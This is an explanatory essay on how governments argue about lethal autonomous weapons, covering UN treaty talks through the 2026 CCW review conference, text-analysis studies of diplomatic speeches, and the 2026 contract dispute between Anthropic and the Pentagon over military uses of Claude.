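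### Six governments in their own words

Six governments from different camps show how the arguments line up with policy. The quotations come from the 2020 review.

| Country | Position by 2020 | Main argument | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Wants a treaty | Machines must not decide to kill | "we cannot allow machines to decide over human life and death" |
| Pakistan | Wants a ban | All four arguments | "illegal, unethical, inhumane, and unaccountable" |
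| China | Would ban use only | Strategic balance and legal doubts | "considerable uncertainties" |
| Russia | Opposes a treaty | Existing law is enough | "very important restrictions" in existing law |
| United States | Opposes a treaty | Existing law is enough, and the weapons may do good | "military and humanitarian benefits" |
| Israel | Opposes a treaty | The weapons may obey the law better than soldiers | "better compliance with the laws of armed conflict" |

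Pakistan also objects to autonomous weapons as "destabilizing for international peace and security". Its rival India is investing in them, so Pakistan has a security reason for wanting a ban as well as moral and legal ones. Austria has no comparable rival, so its foreign minister could put the moral argument first without weakening the country's military position.

Both camps use the accuracy argument. Nicaragua said in 2015 that autonomous weapons would not guarantee the distinction between civilians and combatants. Australia, which is developing such weapons, says the technology helps with the "avoidance of civilian casualties". Test results could shift this dispute either way. If the weapons did well, governments that want them could adopt the language of civilian protection that campaigners used against landmines.

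Governments that oppose a treaty have also easily fitted the accountability argument into their own position. Italy said in 2018 that the weapons leave no gap in accountability as long as people can attribute responsibility to the operators who "decided to field and activate them". Britain told the UN Secretary-General in 2024 that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Campaigners make much the same point to argue that the weapons are unacceptable, but the British government concludes that existing law already deals with the problem.

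The moral argument is harder for its opponents to accommodate, and they have treated it as a threat. In August 2019 the United States warned other governments against stigmatising autonomous weapons. A government has little reason to give that warning unless it thinks stigma could limit what it or its allies can do. Russia told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that the weapons could lead to "the negating of human life", but it has consistently opposed a treaty. By November 2019 it was calling human control subjective and irrelevant to the talks.

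Russia also told the Secretary-General in 2024 that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience cannot be sufficient grounds on their own for restricting a weapon. Austria's submission took the opposite view of the Martens Clause, saying that it lets the law develop as society's concerns change. This disagreement resembles the one between Carpenter and Horowitz over what polls can prove, although Russia's objection would apply even if polls measured public opinion perfectly.

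Some arguments from poorer countries don't fit any of the campaign's four. Ghana said in 2015 that the weapons' supporters evidently believe they "will not be the victims, but that others will". The Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports a Palestinian delegation's warning that armies were likely to test AI-powered systems "on populations of the Global South". India, also concerned about inequality, wants any rules to avoid widening the technology gap between states, which could be a reason to oppose a treaty that preserved the richest armies' lead.

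Governments also leave things out of their statements. None of the 58 states that gave their views at the CCW's April 2015 meeting said it was actively pursuing fully autonomous weapons, according to an article published by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, though several of the armies represented were investing in autonomy.

### Why the 2018 guiding principles leave out dignity

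In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed the ten guiding principles that the GGE had drawn up a year earlier, and added one on the interaction of humans and machines. The 2018 list includes the accuracy, accountability and proliferation arguments. It affirms that the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, that accountability cannot pass to machines, and that governments developing new weapons should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them. Ethics appears only in the introductory text, which mentions "relevant ethical perspectives".

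The delegates knew of the moral objection, since several governments had said in Geneva that machines must not decide who dies. The principles include no reason for omitting it, so any explanation has to be based on the group's rules and its members' positions.

The consensus rule probably did the most to determine which arguments got in. The three that did were worded so that no state had to give anything up. Russia and the United States could agree that existing law applies because they were already saying so to argue that a new treaty was unnecessary. A duty to consider the risk of terrorists acquiring a weapon does not stop a government from building it. But a principle that killing by machine violates human dignity would have condemned a whole class of weapons that the United States did not want stigmatised.

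Dignity was also easier to omit in this forum because, as Rosert and Sauer concede, it is not central to the law of war. The governments most opposed to the weapons also had another demand to pursue. In August 2018, when the group drew up the principles, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control. Such control would address much of the moral objection, and a government can support it for legal or military reasons without accepting any theory of dignity.

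The moral argument has done better in the General Assembly, which can decide by majority vote. In December 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons, including "ethical perspectives". Fiji objected in its reply that machines that take human life reduce people "to data points processed by sensors and algorithms", which is close to the campaign's description of digital dehumanisation. The Philippines asked that all military uses of AI respect human dignity.

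Twelve submissions mentioned the need to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024). Such a ban would protect soldiers as well as civilians, so it comes close to putting the dignity argument into law without using the word "dignity". But a government could also support the ban because it is harder for software to recognise a lawful human target than a tank, so the number of submissions doesn't show how many governments accept the dignity argument.

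### Estimating a state's position from its words

Reading speeches one by one, as Wareham did, is slow and depends on the reader's judgement. Political scientists can instead count words by computer. Finke and Risse, in *Multidimensional conflicts over disarmament and international security* (2024), analysed all 13,773 speeches that governments made between 1993 and 2019 in the First Committee, the part of the General Assembly that deals with disarmament.

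They began with a topic model, a program that groups words by how often they occur in the same speeches. It produced eight topics, including nuclear weapons, landmines and other indiscriminate weapons, and the arms trade. They then combined each country's speeches from each year and used a method called Wordfish to estimate the country's position on every topic.

Wordfish assumes that states on opposite sides of a conflict emphasise different words. It predicts how often a state uses a word as follows:

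log(expected count) = a + b + c × p

Here *a* reflects how much the state says overall, *b* how common the word is, *c* how strongly the word separates the two sides, and *p* the state's position. Suppose, as an invented example, that the word "survivor" has a *c* of 1. A state at position 1 would then use it about 2.7 times as often as a state at position 0 with the same *a*. If "aggression" had a *c* of −1, the first state would use it about a third as often as the second. The program searches for the values that best reproduce the actual word counts. It has no information about which words are humanitarian, so the researchers have to interpret the scale by looking at the words at each end.

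Finke and Risse ran the method 1,000 times for each topic on different samples of words and averaged the results. They then looked for topics on which states lined up in similar ways, and found two underlying conflicts that accounted for about 78 per cent of the variation. In debates on conventional weapons, some states spoke of violence and displaced people, while others spoke of defence and aggression. In debates on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the main division was between defenders and critics of the existing order.

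The results mostly fit what historians would expect. On the scale for conventional weapons, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Cambodia and Honduras were at the humanitarian end, and Russia, China and most Western democracies were towards the security end. Ukraine's speeches became more humanitarian in the early 2000s, then turned sharply back towards security after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. This suggests that a government can quickly change what it says about weapons when another state threatens it.

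American speeches shifted toward humanitarian language under President Obama and back under President Trump, while American policy on autonomous weapons was steadier. The Pentagon's 2012 directive permitted their development, and the Trump administration renewed it in 2018 without substantive changes. A government can therefore change the language of its speeches without changing its position on a particular weapon.

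Autonomous weapons did not form a topic of their own in these speeches, and the general scale is a poor substitute. Brazil was on the security side of the debate on conventional weapons, yet it called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2017. Word counts also work poorly for the accuracy argument. An Australian diplomat who says autonomous weapons will spare civilians uses many of the same words as a Nicaraguan diplomat who says they will kill civilians. The program would tend to place the two close together, so someone still has to read the sentences to tell the arguments apart.

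### Coding the 2024 talks on human control

The InterAgency Institute, an online think tank, used keyword searches and human readers to study which aspects of human control divide delegations, drawing on the 2024 GGE sessions. Almost all delegations say they favour human control in some form. Stop Killer Robots paid for the project, and *Human Control Deadlocks on the GGE on LAWS* explains the method and publishes the data.

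The researchers first searched the transcripts for phrases such as "human control", "human judgment", "human supervision" and "nominal human input", a term the Palestinian delegation proposed in 2023. They removed any sentence that did not concern human control, then sorted the rest by who exercises control, over what, when and how. These four questions come from a 2020 study by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the ICRC. Each question had further keywords, such as "operator" and "commander" for who exercises control, or "legal review" and "rules of engagement" for when.

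The coders gave each statement one of these scores for the aspect of control it addressed:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support | The delegation supports putting this aspect of control into practice |
| 3 | Direct use | The delegation's proposal depends on this aspect |
| 2 | Willing to negotiate | It raises a difficulty and offers a solution |
| 1 | Caveat | It raises a difficulty and offers no solution |
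| 0 | Oppose | It opposes putting this aspect into practice |

Two further codes marked statements whose position was unclear and statements unrelated to the subject. The second was necessary because some keywords, such as "use" and "attack", occur in almost any speech about weapons.

The coders could not see which delegation had spoken, or when. Otherwise, a coder who expected the United States to resist human control might have read an ambiguous American sentence as opposition. This precaution is sensible, especially in a campaign-funded project, but an experienced observer could still guess the speaker from a delegation's favourite phrases, such as "context-appropriate human judgement". The published method mentions no second coder or measure of agreement between coders, but the data are public, so other researchers can check the scores.

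The scale measures positions but not the reasons for them. A delegation that opposes a duty on operators because it wants faster weapons gets the same score as one that thinks commanders should bear the duty instead. The distinction between scores 1 and 2 is more useful to negotiators, since a government that offers a solution probably wants an agreement more than one that only points out difficulties. But a high score doesn't show whether a state's support comes from concern about civilians, accountability or dignity.

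The InterAgency Institute published its preliminary results as a fact sheet. The first version, *Human control and risk* (2025), covered the deadlocks over human control and the risks that states had newly raised. The revised version, *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), added deadlocks over bias, where the concern is that software trained on skewed data will misidentify some groups of people more often than others.

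The bias argument is a new form of the accuracy argument, in which errors fall on particular people instead of on civilians in general. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a joint working paper on bias from Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. Only three of the six had called for a ban by 2020, so the concern can bring together governments that disagree about a treaty. The argument would weaken if better data reduced the bias.

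The agenda limited which arguments could appear in these transcripts. According to SIPRI, the 2024 discussions centred on definitions, the application of the law of war, and measures to ensure compliance and reduce risk. A delegation that wanted to discuss the morality of killing by machine had to do so under one of those topics. Silence about dignity in Geneva is therefore weak evidence that governments don't care about it.

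### Which kinds of state want a ban

In *Predictors of support for a ban on killer robots* (2021), Ondřej Rosendorf argued that states prefer to ban a new weapon in advance when they lack the means or the incentive to develop it. He tested this by estimating how the probability of support varied with each state's characteristics, using a dataset of national positions from a time when some 30 countries supported a ban.

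States were less likely to support a ban as their financial and technological capacities rose. Democracies and autocracies were both less likely to support one than mixed regimes, which combine features of the two. States with a strong humanitarian orientation were more likely to support a ban, as were those more deeply involved in certain arms control agreements.

The result for capacity supports the cynical view that governments condemn the weapons they cannot build. So does Wareham's list of 30 countries, which included no NATO members and only one member of the European Union, Austria. But humanitarian orientation and involvement in arms control were also associated with support, so the cynical view is incomplete. Austria, for example, campaigns against autonomous weapons although it could afford to develop them.

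Democracies may like autonomous weapons because they put fewer soldiers at risk, and soldiers' families vote. Autocrats may like them because machines don't mutiny. Either motive would help explain the pattern for regimes, but the data show only the pattern. The data also compare different states at one time, so they can't show whether a government changes its mind when it becomes richer or signs more treaties. Only about 30 states are supporters, so reclassifying a doubtful case such as China could change the more detailed results.

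Rosendorf warns in his conclusion that it will be "exceedingly difficult" to bring in Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. (Frank Sauer shared the sentence on Twitter, and Altmetric recorded the tweet.) His warning is a reason to ask for rules on human control, as Sauer does. It also implies that a better argument for a ban would have little effect on the states whose participation matters most.

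### Three changes of position

The best way to see what moves governments is to study those that have changed position. China, the Netherlands and Norway all shifted towards supporting new rules, apparently for different reasons.

China, Austria, Colombia and Djibouti joined the list of ban supporters in April 2018, bringing the total to 26 (Stop Killer Robots, 2018). China soon explained that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development or production (Stop Killer Robots, 2019). In 2020 it recommended that the CCW talks continue with the aim of negotiating a binding instrument. The Arms Control Association points out that China defines the weapons so narrowly that its ban would leave out many of the systems armies are likely to use.

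Security interests explain China's 2018 change of position better than arguments do. China had already raised its legal doubts and cited the ban on blinding lasers in 2016, and nothing new in the debate accounts for the change. A ban limited to the use of narrowly defined weapons would restrict China little and put the United States in the awkward position of opposing it. A more charitable reading is that China may want the same arrangement it has for nuclear weapons, which it promises never to use first but keeps in case others break their word.

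The Dutch government used to call a ban "inexpedient and unfeasible", mainly because most AI comes from civilian developers. In May 2019 the Dutch parliament passed a resolution calling for a binding instrument on new weapons technologies, including autonomous weapons. By 2022 the foreign and defence ministers were telling parliament they were committed to international efforts to ban autonomous weapons, particularly through a CCW protocol, according to *The Political Landscape*, a page on autonomousweapons.org.

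Pressure from parliament came first, so it probably mattered. But by 2021 the proposal had also changed. The ICRC and the campaign were both asking for prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest, instead of a ban on all of them. The Netherlands already held that weapons able to change their own goals were unlawful, so it could support a ban on weapons beyond human control without giving up anything it planned to build. Similarly, France rejected a ban in 2019, but by 2024 it wanted to prohibit weapons without human control or a responsible chain of command while allowing partially autonomous ones. These governments seem to have found a version of the rule that suited them, rather than been persuaded that their earlier view was wrong.

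The clearest cause of Norway's change of position is a change of government. Norway warned in 2014 that the weapons could blur accountability, but in August 2018 it still had not decided whether they needed a new treaty. A centre-left coalition took office in October 2021 with a platform that promised steps to regulate the weapons' development. In 2024 Norway told the Secretary-General that it supported a binding instrument to prohibit certain autonomous weapons, arguing that a prohibition has to be binding to mean anything. The idea was already circulating before the election, since in June 2020 the state pension fund's ethics committee had recommended excluding lethal autonomous weapons from the fund's investments. Norway changed its position while a member of NATO, so alliance with the United States did not rule out such a change.

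A politician's promise may change little, as in Canada's case. In December 2019, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau instructed his foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. In its 2024 submission, while Trudeau was still in office, Canada said it was unclear what gaps in the law a new instrument would fill.

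## The 2026 UN review conference and what decided its outcome

Changes of position like Norway's and the Netherlands' gradually produced a majority for new rules. By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, Human Rights Watch reported, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. In November the parties met in Geneva for the Seventh Review Conference. These conferences, held about every five years, review the convention and decide on new work. After five days and a night of bargaining, the parties had not agreed to negotiate new rules.

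### Three years of drafting

In 2023 the parties told the GGE to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration with no legal force, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could both take part without conceding anything. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. At its second session in 2024 the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented a "rolling text" that combined states' earlier proposals, and delegates revised it from then on.

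Supporters of a treaty also used the General Assembly, which can vote. In May 2025 it held two days of informal consultations in New York, where countries outside the CCW could speak. According to Stop Killer Robots, 156 states backed a resolution later that year calling on the CCW to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation". The resolution was only a recommendation, so the decision remained with the CCW. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but Robert in den Bosch expected states to miss that deadline, ThePrint reported.

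The human role in an attack was one of the hardest points to agree on. The rolling text required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the version discussed in January 2026, the chair had moved this phrase from the section on existing law to the section on duties specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move mattered because a government can accept a reminder of existing law more easily than a new duty.

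By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment", as several delegations quoted it, and its stated purpose was to ensure compliance with the law. In this wording, "human" describes the judgment but not necessarily the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the group's last day that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control.

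### The cuts of September 2026

On 3 September, with a day and a half left, in den Bosch presented a new draft that deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. In the December 2025 version, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting, records him explaining that some delegations would not accept "shall" because treaties use it, but that "should" might have weakened duties states already had.

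Switzerland called the new draft a minimum and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil said that further dilution would be "untenable". On the last day, American and Russian opposition made diplomats doubt that there would be any agreement (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after further deletions. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only the law of war, not international law as a whole.

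Switzerland and Brazil still accepted the report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, records their speeches at a preparatory meeting three days later. Switzerland welcomed a "positive development" but regretted the omissions, and Brazil praised a "solid set of elements" but listed what was missing. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

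Treaty supporters did gain an agreed definition, which the group had failed to reach for years. It depends on what a weapon can do. In den Bosch put on record that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, so a government can't exempt a weapon by saying that it was built for something else. He also explained the exception for a "specific group of targets". A weapon can fall outside the definition if officers pick out a particular enemy formation for it to attack, but it falls inside if they specify only a class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon finds them itself.

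### What the four arguments left in the report

| Argument | What delegates kept | What they cut or did not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Limits on weapons that cannot comply with the law of war, and measures against bias | Predictability and reliability, and an explicit ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate or limit |
| Accountability | People remain responsible and cannot pass responsibility to machines | Traceability |
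| Dignity | No explicit mention | The reference to ethics, and a ban on targeting people |
| Proliferation | General measures to reduce risk | The duty not to make, stockpile or transfer unlawful weapons |

Delegates kept the parts of the accuracy argument that restate existing law. The ICRC (2026) had argued in August that the draft's provisions on predictability and on effects that users cannot anticipate also restated existing law, because they applied the old ban on indiscriminate attacks to new weapons. Opponents disagreed, and In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard terms such as predictability as agreed parts of the law of war. These delegations may have feared that accepting the terms would give others new standards for judging their weapons.

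The sentence on responsibility is a clear success for the accountability argument, but it requires little of governments. Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in March, and Britain, which sees no gap in the law, says the same thing. Traceability would have made it more demanding. If nobody can reconstruct why a weapon attacked a group of refugees, investigators will struggle to show which officer or engineer was at fault.

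Human control could satisfy several of the arguments at once, which helps explain why it survived. But delegates justified it as a way to comply with the law, so a government could argue that it needs less human control once its machines comply reliably. A rule based on the dignity argument would not weaken this way.

The report contains nothing that specifically reflects that argument. The GGE's 2018 principles mentioned ethics, but this time delegates cut the reference. The ICRC also proposed that the July draft include a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and it listed the ban among the outstanding issues after the group had finished. The report restates existing law, which forbids attacks on civilians but allows an army to let a machine choose which enemy soldiers to kill.

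The proliferation argument did little better. Armenia wanted the report to address transfers of the weapons and their diversion to unauthorised users, and said the draft of 3 September did not.

It is hard to tell how much any argument influenced what stayed in the final text. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important for complying with the law, as long as each state could decide how to exercise it. The final wording is compatible with that position.

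### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Russia held up the start of the review conference on Monday 16 November in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes similar disputes at earlier meetings, where some states blocked observers or refused to confirm the rules of procedure.

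Most parties supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol, and a dozen states were willing to finish it within a year. Jurist reported that by the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument.

Løvold describes how the wording changed in private. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he bases part of his account on what delegates told him.

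| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, at first presumed to be a protocol |
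| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold reports that Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" even in the 2:00 version. That version already left open whether the instrument would be binding, so Russia was refusing to start a negotiation rather than refusing to accept a treaty.

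The mandate runs through 2027 and 2028. The GGE will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Jurist, and the parties will then decide. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, also reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward". He had a point, because the previous mandate covered only the elements of an instrument and this one covers the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty". The ICRC regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate.

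The role of the United States is less clear. It favoured voluntary norms at the conference, and Løvold says both it and Russia gradually weakened the text, but he attributes the final refusals to Russia. The Associated Press likewise reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia. Because Russia refused, the American delegation may never have had to decide whether to block negotiations alone.

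### The reasons the opposing states gave

At the preparatory meeting, Russia repeated that existing law is enough and said it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional preventive restrictions. It also thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, but that claim depends on test results armies rarely publish.

The American delegation asked for more time, saying the group still had to work out how existing law applies to the weapons and when an army must review a weapon again after modifying it. It proposed a mandate lasting several years, with technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each state follows the law. These are real questions, and France also wanted experts to examine some of them. But Norway pointed out that states need not answer them before negotiating. In the early 2000s, when CCW parties negotiated rules on explosives left behind after wars, their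 mandate provided for expert meetings alongside the negotiations.

India emphasised that countries face different security situations, and warned against rules that would hinder legitimate research or stigmatise new technology. Türkiye said that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding treaty. Because it is not a party to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, it also did not want its agreement to the report to imply that it had accepted the protocol's rules.

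Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but objected that a treaty would be premature, and hardly effective, if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join. This is the strongest case for waiting, because it does not assume that the weapons are harmless or that the law is clear. It would be more persuasive if those states had said under what conditions they would join.

Some of these reasons may matter less than they appear to. People in the corridors said the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations. If that is true, no argument made in Geneva that week could have changed its answer.

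### How a few states held out against the majority

The 70 CCW parties that supported negotiations in September were 55 per cent of the membership, a simple majority. A two-thirds majority would have required 86. The proposal would have passed that threshold by 12 votes in November if every party had voted and the 98 states counted by Stop Killer Robots had all been parties and voted in favour. That margin is uncertain because some of the 98 were only "open" to negotiating.

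Under consensus, though, the states that want the least have the strongest bargaining position. If the conference had collapsed, Russia would have kept its freedom to develop the weapons, while the majority would have lost the only forum where it was discussing them with the major military powers. Supporters of a treaty therefore had a reason to accept almost any text, and Russia knew it. In September, Switzerland and Brazil had likewise accepted cuts they had warned against two days earlier.

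This also limits what further persuasion can achieve. Convincing another 20 governments would have isolated Russia further but not removed its veto. Isolation may have had some effect, since Russia wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions" in September but accepted a mandate in November to produce an instrument by 2028. Accepting the mandate carried little risk for Russia because the parties must also agree by consensus on what the instrument says and whether it is binding.

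The consensus rule also helps the majority. Russia, the United States, India and Israel all joined the consensus on the September report, so campaigners can quote its passages on human judgement and responsibility to them. If a stronger text had passed by majority vote, those states could have rejected and ignored it.

### Taking the issue to another forum

The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2015 open letter, concluded in *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) that "we must take the issue elsewhere". Løvold reached the same conclusion. Supporters could ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, or a group of willing governments could write a treaty on their own, as others did on landmines and cluster munitions.

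Panama suggested looking at a route inside the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can have a conference called to consider a new protocol, and treaty supporters already have that majority. But the majority would only get them a meeting, and if the parties again insisted on consensus there, the result could be the same.

Both opponents of a treaty and other states want to stay in the CCW. Russia calls moving the talks elsewhere "counterproductive", and India warns against parallel sets of rules. South Korea wants every major power involved. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but fears that spreading the talks over several forums would deepen divisions. Brazil also prefers the CCW, though it said the goal "cannot be indefinitely postponed".

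A treaty written elsewhere would not bind Russia or the United States, but it could still affect them. Rosert and Sauer found that even states outside the landmine treaty largely complied with it. That influence depended heavily on stigma. The moral argument that delegates cut from the Geneva text might create stigma more effectively than the legal arguments they kept. Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines, because outsiders often can't tell whether a person or a machine chose the target.

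The new mandate makes such a move less likely for now, because governments that want a treaty but prefer to have it in the CCW can wait until 2028 to decide whether to leave.

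## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

At the UN, the United States argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Pentagon took a similar position with its suppliers and demanded the right to use their AI for anything the law allows. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within weeks the refusal had led to a public fight with the president, and pollsters were asking Americans which side they supported.

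### From contract terms to blacklisting

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always prohibited those two uses. The limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see or stop what the Pentagon did with the model. At first the limits did not trouble the Pentagon, which gave the company a Top Secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

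That autumn the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

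Amodei refused on 26 February. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

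### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei's main argument on autonomous weapons was about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said Anthropic would not knowingly supply a product that endangered American troops and civilians. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

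This is the contingent form of the accuracy argument, extended to the army's own soldiers. Amodei added that without proper oversight the weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". That sounds closer to an argument for human decision-making, but it too would no longer apply once somebody built the guardrails. He did not appeal to the dignity of the people killed or warn of an arms race. He objected to surveillance on different grounds, calling it "incompatible with democratic values", an objection that no technical improvement would remove.

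Principle played some part in Amodei's view of autonomous weapons. In a January essay that discussed both surveillance and autonomous weapons, he had called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", a fear that more accurate weapons would not calm and might make worse. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". But in its negotiations over weapons, the company relied on the shortcomings of the technology. In an email of 15 January, Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from knowing how the models fail, not from second-guessing the military.

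### How the government answered

Trump and Hegseth replied that a company had no right to decide, without arguing that Claude was reliable enough. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and Trump wrote that he would never let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights.

The Pentagon also said it had no intention of removing humans from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). If so, Anthropic was asking it to rule out something it did not plan to do. Fortune noted that the two sides might still define "autonomous" differently. A government can also refuse to promise a supplier that it won't do something, even if it never intends to do it.

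Michael made the most practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer facing an incoming attack would hardly have time for that. This is a good objection to the procedure, but it does not answer the claim that the model makes mistakes.

Supporters of the government made its case in terms of democracy. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, argued that the terms of war should be set "by those most accountable to the American people". Accountability here means that voters can remove the people who make the rules. The accountability argument concerns a different kind of accountability, and a government could provide either kind without the other.

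### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had invoked two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March (Axios, *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic*, 2026) and ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had warned in his memorandum that the company might disable or alter Claude during operations, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

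The federal appeals court in Washington, however, declined in April to suspend the designation, and on 25 September upheld it by two votes to one under a broader 2018 procurement law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product.

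On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Neither court had to decide whether AI is fit to choose targets, so the rulings provide little evidence about the strength of either side's argument on that point.

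### Who took sides, and what changed

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". Some OpenAI employees disagreed with their company's choice and joined Google employees in a court brief supporting Anthropic. Jeff Dean, a senior Google researcher, publicly defended Anthropic, according to Briefly's *Anthropic's Pentagon fight boosts Claude to No. 1 on app stores*.

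Jack Shanahan's support was more surprising because he had no obvious reason to want the Pentagon to lose. He is a retired general who had run Project Maven, the Pentagon AI programme that Google left after its employees protested. In OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026), he calls Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and, in another use of the reliability argument, says large language models are "not ready for prime time in national security settings".

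The other briefs for Anthropic came from many kinds of groups, including former military leaders, civil liberties organisations, technology trade associations and Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026). AFPI filed the only brief supporting the government in the Washington case. The broad support for Anthropic is poor evidence of views on autonomous weapons, because many of these groups would have objected to the government punishing a contractor whatever the contract said.

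Rocco (2026), in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports that former defence and intelligence officials from both parties asked Congress to investigate the designation. In *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026), Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that the answer was to repair democratic institutions rather than look for the more ethical company.

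The dispute changed contracts more than it changed anyone's position on autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" became the Pentagon's standard term, and Anthropic had given up most of its other restrictions. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. By April, other parts of the government were discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, for cybersecurity. Anthropic's argument about reliability did not get it the clause it wanted, even though Hegseth had called the concern understandable.

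### Reliability, human decision and military need in the polls

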